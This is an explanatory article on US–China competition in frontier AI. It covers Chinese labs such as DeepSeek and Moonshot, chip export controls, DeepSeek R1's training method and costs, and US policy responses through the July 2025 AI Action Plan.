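# Chinese AI labs and US competition: whether to treat China as a peer in frontier AI

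## What it means to call China a peer in frontier AI

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies have led since chatbots became a mass product in late 2022, with the best Chinese companies some months behind. People in Washington have argued about the size of that gap and what the US government should do about it since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek described the model as level with American rivals at a fraction of the cost, according to CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise*.

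People debating US competition with Chinese AI labs often call China a "peer" or deny that it is one. The word has three meanings, and some of the disagreement comes from people switching between them.

### Three meanings of "peer"

Calling China a peer in frontier AI can mean three things. The first is that its models equal or nearly equal the best American ones, which tests can count for or against. The second is that China is a rival American planners must take into account, whatever the gap in capability. Researchers at the bank JPMorganChase use the word this way when they call the two countries "peer competitors" whose contest is a matter of national security. The third is that Washington has to negotiate with the Chinese government, because AI rules that left it out would not work.

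Someone can accept one of these without accepting the others. For example, Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more", and then set out how the United States could win (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Two weeks later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, published its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) put the model, the most capable Chinese one it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier.

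Someone who trusts the eight-month estimate can deny that China is a peer in capability and still put China at the centre of every plan, since passing laws and building data centres can easily take longer than that. The estimate also doesn't settle whether to negotiate. A country well behind may still have models dangerous enough to justify an agreement, while Washington might not trust a country that had caught up to keep one.

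### Models, weights and benchmarks

A model of this kind consists mostly of its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, and open-weight if the developer publishes them. Anyone can download, alter and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it once it is published.

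Calling a model "open" can overstate how accessible it is. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, uses the term to refer only to the weights, not the training data or code. Most people who download Kimi K3 can't run it, because it takes up about 1.56 terabytes and the set-up Mozilla lists for it uses 64 or more specialised chips.

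Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. CAISI likens its method to a school exam in which the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. It uses a statistical fit to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A Chinese model's lag is how many months earlier an American model first reached the same level.

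How far China appears to trail depends on the choice of benchmarks. On those DeepSeek picked for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's set, which includes tasks that only a small group has seen, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, then about eight months old. CAISI committed to its set before seeing the results, which makes its choice more credible. Still, neither organization is disinterested, since DeepSeek had a model to promote and CAISI belongs to the government that restricts China's access to chips.

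### The companies

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it largely out of the fund until 2026, when the lab first took outside money. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reported that Liang still holds 67.4% after the latest round. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* lists two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, and the chipmaker SMIC among the new shareholders. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models.

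Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, also releases open-weight models, under the name Kimi. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, and its last private fundraising valued it at about $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, where the computer scientist Tang Jie and other faculty and alumni founded it in 2019. Moonshot's Yang was one of Tang's students. Z.ai's GLM models are also open-weight.

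Alibaba's case is more mixed. The company sells goods and cloud computing, and its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. But in November 2026, Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that the company had kept the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, private. The earlier Qwen3-Max was closed too.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, owns Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China. But the company lags Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance founder joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026). Its research team, Seed, released an open model called Seed-OSS in 2025. Zhu Wenjia, one of the team's managers, said in December 2026 that ByteDance was not at the front of this wave of AI and was fairly far behind the frontier labs. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, which reported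 the remarks in *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐* (2026), called it rare for ByteDance to discuss its models in such detail.

None of the five is an arm of the Chinese state, so "China" is a loose name for the Americans' competitors. Chinese developers must file any public-facing model with regulators before launch. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian reviewed more than 6,000 of these records and found that private companies, rather than the state, drive development. The registry omits internal and non-public work, so it cannot show everything the state does, but it is evidence against the idea of a single national project.

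The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is still privately held; Anthropic, which makes Claude and listed its shares in November 2026; and Google, part of Alphabet, which makes Gemini. All three mostly keep their models closed, as does Elon Musk's xAI. Meta, which owns Facebook, was for years the main exception, with its open-weight Llama models. But in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its first fully closed model, according to City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026).

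American companies still publish weights, though usually not those of their best models. Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic* lists Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi, and OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) judged that, at the end of that year, no American open model matched the top Chinese ones. As a result, many published figures for "the gap" compare open models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, but not the same, because some Chinese models, such as Qwen4-Max, are closed and some American ones, such as Gemma, are open.

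### Why chips matter most

Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from very large numbers of specialised chips. American companies have far more compute than Chinese companies and far more money to buy it. According to Chan's testimony, Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft intended to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone.

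Washington has little control over the other ingredients. Many of the ideas appear in published papers, and Chinese researchers have made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by a count for 2022 that Chan cites. Washington has more control over chips because they are physical goods whose supply depends on very few companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and had 90% or more of the Chinese market before 2023. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them using lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. American export rules also cover certain foreign-made products, so Washington can put pressure on companies outside its borders.

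Without ASML's best machines, Chinese manufacturers have to print the finest features in several passes on older equipment, which produces more faulty chips and makes each good one cost more. Chan calls manufacturing capacity China's main near-term bottleneck. He argues that the controls provide real leverage but that using them weakens it. They pushed Beijing into an all-out effort to build its own supply chain, he says, and Chinese chips had 41% of the domestic market by 2025.

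### What Washington believed before 2025

The beliefs of this earlier period shaped policies that outlasted them. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 15 technologists, executives and former officials set up by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report. The commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within ten years, and they wanted American chipmaking to stay two generations ahead, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).

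All three senses of "peer" appear in the commission's work. Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called China "an AI peer in many areas", which is a claim about capability. The body of the report dropped the qualifier and called China "already an AI peer", in a passage quoted in Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Schmidt and Work also treated China as a rival, writing that the United States must win the competition. The commissioners treated it as a counterpart by recommending regular high-level talks with Beijing, according to VentureBeat.

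But Schmidt and Work's verdict on capability does not apply to the current debate. It came more than a year before ChatGPT, when "AI" covered a wide field, and they singled out China's use of AI for surveillance. A country could lead in surveillance and still be well behind in general-purpose language models, as China soon seemed to be.

*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security on 7 October 2022, announced licence requirements for advanced computing chips, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and chip-making equipment. The equipment rules applied to factories in China making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past set thresholds, with a presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned factories. Americans also needed a licence to help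 factories making such chips in China produce them. The stated reasons were weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. Officials mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but as a contributor to its military and surveillance. A second round of controls followed in October 2023.

By early 2024, the common view was that Chinese companies were well behind and relied on American technology. In February, the New York Times cited more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers in reporting that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI and might be falling further behind. The article, which OODA Loop excerpted, used the Chinese start-up 01.AI as its main example because it had built on technology from Meta's Llama. The research group EleutherAI replied that the reporters had misread their source and that 01.AI had followed ordinary practice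 in the field. EleutherAI took no position on who was ahead.

Better evidence of dependence came from inside China. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that in March 2024 researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence told Premier Li Qiang that most Chinese language models were built on Meta's Llama and that the country had "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". The researchers may have been seeking funding, but they had no reason to give Meta undue credit. However, *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (2024), by the American research institute NBR, described start-ups building on Llama while large companies such as Baidu promoted their own models.

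That picture was already becoming outdated by the summer. In *China closing the AI gap with the rest of the world*, Tobin and Metz reported for the New York Times that several Chinese companies had just unveiled systems that rivaled leading American ones. In September 2025, Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. That month, 63% of the new adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models, according to a Stanford analysis reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

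### Who acts in Washington

The White House sets the overall strategy and conducts the diplomacy. Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the export controls, and CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests the models. The same department therefore measures the gap between US and Chinese AI and controls the main tool for widening it.

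The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigates and holds hearings but cannot advance legislation. Chan testified at its hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", so the members had assumed the rivalry before any witness spoke about capability.

People can cite an eight-month lag to argue for tighter chip controls, on the ground that the lead is worth protecting, or for looser ones, on the ground that the controls failed to keep China further back. They can also cite it to argue for talks. So when someone in Washington or in the industry invokes Chinese progress, it is important to establish what gap they claim, what evidence they have for it, and which policy they are using it to support.

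## DeepSeek's R1 model and Washington's response, January to May 2025

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024, with a paper that put its training cost at $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training V3 further to reason through problems. Washington paid little attention to V3. But a week after R1 came out, American technology shares fell sharply and Trump brought up DeepSeek in a speech to House Republicans.

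R1 was the evidence that a Chinese company had almost caught up with the best American reasoning model, but the evidence that it had done so cheaply came from V3. People often confused the two models. Meyer (2025), for example, wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that DeepSeek had released R1 in December and trained it for under $6 million. DeepSeek actually released V3 that month, and spent nearly all of that money training it.

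### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

V3 is a "mixture of experts". It contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training computation rises roughly in proportion to the parameters used per token, so V3 needed about an eighteenth of the computation of a model of the same size that used all its parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

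The engineers saved more by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process. They also had the chips exchange data while computing instead of stopping to do it. This mattered because they were using H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China after the 2022 export controls, with slower connections between chips.

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released a model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek did publish one, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers started with the base version of V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program scored every attempt on whether the answer was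 right and in the required format, and the researchers then compared each score with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An older method called PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should do. DeepSeek avoided the expense of a second model by using the group average instead.

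At this stage, the model learned by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning, without worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check and revise its own work, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1 itself, the researchers started with thousands of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and ordinary training on examples.

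### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1 on a range of benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Competition programming (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
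| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 were about level in mathematics and competition programming, while o1 was ahead in science and code editing and far ahead in factual recall. DeepSeek's researchers took o1's scores from official reports instead of running the model themselves, because its service was hard to reach from mainland China. The two models may therefore not have been tested under the same conditions.

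Some evidence also came from outside DeepSeek. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two anonymous answers, R1 tied for first place on 24 January with o1 and an experimental Google model, after the site adjusted for length and formatting. These votes measure users' preferences, which can differ from a model's capabilities.

DeepSeek's claim to have matched o1 was fair for tasks with checkable answers, the kind its training method suits best. R1 came out about a month after the version of o1 it matched on those tasks, and four months after o1-preview. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, but had not yet released it.

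### What the $5.6 million counted

The figure is a multiplication. DeepSeek counted the hours its chips spent on V3's official training run and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

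The main stage took under two months on 2,048 chips. In the same paper, DeepSeek wrote that the total left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Because the total covers only rent, it also leaves out salaries and the price of buying a cluster. Nor does it include the training of an earlier, internal model from the R1 series. DeepSeek tuned V3's chat version partly on that model's outputs, but 5,000 hours is far too few to have included the model's training.

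DeepSeek later revised its paper to include R1's own costs, which were 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, on top of V3's. The final runs behind R1 cost about $5.9 million in total. The researchers did not count the hours they had spent testing the method on a smaller model using A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Nobody outside the company had these numbers in January 2025.

The V3 figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas relating a model's size and data to its training compute to estimate that V3 needed about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 was an efficient model, but the compute it required was in line with those formulas.

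Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted the $6 million figure for V3's training run but rejected the idea that DeepSeek had done for that sum what cost American companies billions. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, but said he could not be certain the reports were true. If they were, the run used about 4% of the company's chips, and the chips together had cost roughly 180 times as much as the run. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* reports that, according to the April 2025 House investigation, High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had put at least $420 million into the company.

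### The market fall and the first reactions

DW reported that by Monday 27 January DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% that day, and the company lost close to $600 billion in value, which BusinessNow.mt called the largest single-day loss in history. Meyer put the fall across US stocks at over $1 trillion.

V3's price had been public for a month before investors reacted. They may have been slow to notice it, or R1 may have convinced them that a cheap model could be very good. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that investors thought a company could now follow close behind the leaders and capture much of the gain without paying to be first. If so, the leaders would have less reason to buy chips.

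Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price baffling. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on training better models because those are worth so much more. The huge spending plans for 2026 that Chan described to Congress support his argument.

Trump told House Republicans that evening at his golf resort near Miami that DeepSeek's release was a "wake-up call" for American industry, which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win", according to The Hill's *Trump*. He also welcomed the cheaper method because American companies would not have to spend as much. Business Standard quoted him as saying, "I view that as a positive, as an asset."

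Trump treated China as a rival to plan against, in the terms of the previous section, but not as an equal. He did not claim that it had caught up, and in a longer passage that Townhall printed, he said of Americans that "we always have the ideas" and "We're always first", and promised to "unleash our tech companies". The Daily Wire's *'Should Be A Wake-Up Call'* reported that he also reminded his audience that he had revoked Joe Biden's AI regulations the week before.

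On the same day, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan. He had just announced Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion plan for data centres that would need enormous numbers of Nvidia chips, which are made in Taiwan. Trager told Meyer the two policies were "in clear tension" because the tariff would make the data centres much more expensive.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump had put in charge of AI policy, wrote that R1 showed the AI race would be "very competitive". He said he was confident in the United States but that it could not be complacent. Sacks also argued that DeepSeek proved Trump right to scrap Biden's safety rules, because they had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Trump had also revoked the rules before the market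 fell, so Sacks was using DeepSeek to defend a decision already made.

Members of Congress were less positive. House Speaker Mike Johnson attacked China over AI at the same event, according to Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025). The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that week that lawmakers and companies were calling for tighter chip export controls. Within two weeks, Republican Darin LaHood and Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. LaHood called the threat from the company "alarming". Asked about DeepSeek afterward, Trump again called it a good development, according to KERO's *Bipartisan effort to ban DeepSeek on government devices amid national security concerns*.

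### A Sputnik moment?

On 26 January Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump ally, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the shock led Congress to create NASA and pay for far more science teaching. People who used the comparison usually wanted a similar burst of effort.

The Sputnik comparison describes the shock well but gets the order of events wrong. The Soviet Union reached orbit first, whereas DeepSeek had matched a kind of model that OpenAI released months earlier. DeepSeek was, however, the first to publish the weights of such a capable reasoning model, along with the method for making it. That mattered to companies deciding what to build on, but it is not evidence that China had moved ahead in capability.

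### Had the export controls failed?

Others concluded that the chip controls had failed or even backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fell, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by giving Chinese engineers a reason to get more from limited computing resources. The controls also cost American chip companies sales.

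DeepSeek's paper on V3 offers some support for the view that export controls drove the company's efficiency gains. Its engineers worked hard to hide the delay when chips exchange data, and Nvidia had slowed the connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. Amodei disagreed that the controls were the main cause. He thought DeepSeek's chip supply was within a factor of two or three of its American competitors' and that it employed very talented engineers. American companies were pursuing the same kinds of efficiency gains without being subject to the controls.

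R1 was also a poor test of the controls in force when it came out. H800s were legal to sell to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek could probably buy the chips it trained on lawfully. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, and could take another year or two to have their full effect. He said the capacity gap would grow as American companies installed the latest chips.

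DeepSeek's success in January 2025 shows that the first version of the export controls had a gap, which officials had already closed, but not that the later version would fail. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) therefore called for "smarter" controls, and Amodei argued for stricter ones.

The disagreement is about whether efficient methods replace chips or make them more useful. If a method lets a company reach the frontier with few chips, denying it chips achieves little. But if the method works just as well for a company with many times more chips, that company stays ahead. The second view is stronger on this point because DeepSeek had published its methods, so American companies could use them too. However, it assumes that having more chips keeps producing better models.

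### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei considered V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". His argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as companies put more into training them. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Better methods and hardware shift the whole curve, so if efficiency doubles, the 40% model costs $5 million.

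He applied this to V3 as follows:

1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls by about four times a year.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best-known model at the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o were about a year old. An equally good model should by then cost three to four times less.
3. V3 was worse than those models, by an amount he put at about a factor of two in training cost. A model that much weaker should cost only half as much to train.
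4. Multiplying these together, V3 would be right on trend if it cost about eight times less than the American models.
5. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and V3 about $5.6 million. So V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The trend predicted an eightfold drop in cost, so V3, at $5.6 million, fell short of it only if Sonnet cost less than about $45 million. Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, but "a few" tens of millions sounds like less than that, so his figures support his conclusion that V3 fell short.

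It is sensitive to them, though. Amodei himself described V3 as close to American models "7-10 months older", which is less than the full year he allowed for costs to fall. His rate of four times a year was a guess. His team's published estimate, from 2020, was 1.68 times a year, though it covered only improvements in algorithms and he thought progress had since sped up. And he gave no calculation for the factor of two. Changing these assumptions moves the break-even point a long way:

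| Assumptions | How much cheaper V3 should be | V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's | 8 times | $45 million |
| Costs fall 4 times a year over 7–10 months; V3 weaker by a factor of 2 | 4.5 to 6.3 times | $25–35 million |
| Costs fall 4 times a year over 12 months; V3 just as good | 4 times | $22 million |
| Costs fall 1.68 times a year over 12 months; V3 weaker by a factor of 2 | 3.4 times | $19 million |

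If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper. That is below trend on Amodei's assumptions, about on trend with the shorter interval, and ahead of trend in the last two rows of the table, so "on-trend at best" is too strong. His broader point holds under all of these changes. Even if Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper, which would beat the least demanding trend in the table by less than a factor of three. That is far less than the hundredfold saving people imagined when they compared $6 million with billions.

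Amodei's claim also calls for caution because he was judging a competitor, partly on his own company's internal tests, and may not have counted Sonnet's costs the way DeepSeek counted V3's. His public example was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost customers about ten times less than the original GPT-4 had 15 months earlier, while outscoring it on almost all benchmarks. That price drop is faster than fourfold a year, which helps his case, but prices also depend on how much profit a company chooses to take.

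Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 contained real innovations and was a bigger achievement than R1, which he said was probably very cheap to produce once V3 existed. DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000 for R1, which supports this. He also thought it mattered geopolitically that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was Chinese. He estimated that China was 7 to 10 months behind and used that estimate to argue for keeping advanced chips away from it.

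### What policymakers did

Some of the responses were meant to speed up American companies, and others to hold back Chinese ones. The most popular idea, banning DeepSeek from government devices, was meant to keep Chinese software away from official data and did little toward either goal.

| Date | Response | Who | Main aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | Decoupling bill | Josh Hawley (Republican) | Hold China back | Still in committee in July 2026 |
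| From 31 January | Bans on state devices | Governors of Texas, New York, Virginia and others | Protect government data | Took effect by governors' orders |
| 6 February | Bill to ban DeepSeek on federal devices | Gottheimer (Democrat), LaHood (Republican) | Protect government data | Not passed by June 2026 |
| 11 February | Paris speech | Vice-President JD Vance | Speed up American companies | Statement of policy |
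| 16 April | Report on DeepSeek | House Select Committee, both parties | Hold China back | Congress adopted part of it in December |
| 8 May | "Winning the AI Race" hearing | Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz (Republican) | Speed up American companies | Led to no law by itself |

**Speeding up American companies.** Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris two weeks after the market fall. He told the governments there that the future of AI would be won by building things such as power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Most of the speech warned Europe against heavy regulation. Without naming DeepSeek, he also cautioned against cheap technology that authoritarian governments subsidise and export, and promised to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain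 declined to.

The Senate hearing in May had a similar theme. Cruz argued that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, and should not copy European rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman testified that American models were the best in the world but that their lead in time was not large. He opposed requiring government approval before a model's release, although two years earlier he had told another Senate committee that he favoured licensing the most powerful models. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. By that standard, the country with the best models could still lose. The other two witnesses were Lisa Su, who ran the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator, who ran the cloud company CoreWeave. All four led companies that stood to gain from faster building and lighter rules.

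Senator Josh Hawley's bill went furthest in trying to hold back Chinese companies. In his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), Hawley said that every dollar and gigabyte of data flowing into Chinese AI would end up working against the United States. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), would ban trade with China, in either direction, in any technology or intellectual property that could contribute to AI. On its face, that includes downloading DeepSeek's weights. Anyone who deliberately broke the ban would face criminal penalties under the main export control law, including up to 20 years in prison.

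The bill would also ban Americans from doing AI research with Chinese companies, universities or laboratories, with fines of up to $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals. Its investment ban covers only Chinese AI firms that also help the military, build surveillance tools or have links to human rights abuses. This is narrower than Hawley's announcement, which describes a ban on American companies investing in Chinese AI development.

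Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could damage American technical dominance instead of protecting it. Cutting off joint work would also do some harm to American laboratories, because many of the field's researchers are Chinese and they publish a great deal. No other senator cosponsored the bill, and it had not left the Judiciary Committee by July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025).

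The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had more influence. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, published its investigation of DeepSeek on 16 April. The summary of *DeepSeek Unmasked* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers as Chinese law requires, and using restricted chips, and said it had very probably copied American models. It recommended stronger export controls and preparation for "strategic surprise" in AI. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) covered the investigation alongside a licence requirement that the government had just imposed on the H20, a chip Nvidia was still selling to China.

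The evidence for these charges varies. DeepSeek's censorship is easy to demonstrate, but the House Select Committee on the CCP exaggerated it. The committee announced in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses were manipulated to suppress content on subjects such as Taiwan and democracy. That figure makes sense only for questions on those subjects, not for all responses. The investigators also found that the app used China Mobile's infrastructure, which matters because the US government lists China Mobile as a Chinese military company, but they conceded that the extent of the data transmission was unconfirmed, according to CyberScoop. The count of more than 60,000 chips came from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and some of those chips had been legal to buy.

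The committee offered very little on capability. Its summary opens by quoting an unnamed American AI executive, who dismissed talk of an 18-month American lead and said "it's closer to three months". R1's results in mathematics and coding are roughly consistent with that, but Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months is more than twice as long, and he, unlike the executive, explained which models he was comparing. The policy did not depend on the size of the lead, however. Krishnamoorthi, quoted in South Asian Herald, called for both closing export loopholes and investing in American innovation.

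Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia followed within two weeks. Texas and Virginia had Republican governors, and New York had a Democrat. Gottheimer and LaHood modelled their bill for federal devices on the TikTok ban that Biden signed in 2022, according to GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*. The bill would ban the DeepSeek app, and any successor from High-Flyer, from executive agencies' devices. It was still pending in the House in June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*. In June 2025, Moolenaar introduced a wider bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, after Reuters reported that a senior US official believed DeepSeek was helping China's military, according to ThePrint.

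The case for these bans is much stronger for the app, which sends users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, than for the weights, which people can run on their own computers without sending DeepSeek anything. Microsoft acted on this distinction by offering R1 to customers on its own cloud while barring its employees from using the app, a ban Smith described to the senators in May. Censorship, however, can remain in the weights wherever they run.

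### What became law

None of these bills had passed on its own by mid-2026. A selective tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026), last updated that August, lists only one stand-alone AI law as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent. Congress instead acted on DeepSeek through the annual defence bill, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025).

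Two sections of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act name DeepSeek. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gave the Defense Department 30 days to order the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems, including the weights as well as the app. Contractors also may not use this AI in their work for the department. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* requires intelligence agencies to remove the DeepSeek application from their national security systems. Both sections allow exceptions for research and national security. Neither covers civilian agencies, which Gottheimer and LaHood had wanted to include.

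The law is milder towards other Chinese companies. Section 1532 only requires the defence secretary to consider excluding AI from those he judges to be a security risk, so the department could comply without banning Alibaba's Qwen. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) overstates the section's reach by describing it as prohibiting AI systems from China in general.

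The same law also restricts American investment in Chinese AI and chips, and this is the part most likely to hold Chinese companies back. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) calls the investment restrictions possibly the law's most significant measure for separating the two countries' technology. They build on restrictions Biden introduced by executive order in 2023, before R1. Congress gave the Treasury Department clear authority to revise those rules and authorised $150 million a year for two years to run the programme, about nine times what the department had asked for in early 2024.

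## The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the argument over calling it a race

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", on 23 July, while Congress was still debating what to do about DeepSeek. The plan starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Trump had ordered it on 23 January, four days before the market reacted to R1, so DeepSeek did not prompt it, but R1 gave officials a much more convincing rival to point to.

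The plan's three signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The White House's announcement (2025) quoted Rubio as calling victory "non-negotiable". Trump said at the launch that America had started the AI race and would win it, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025).

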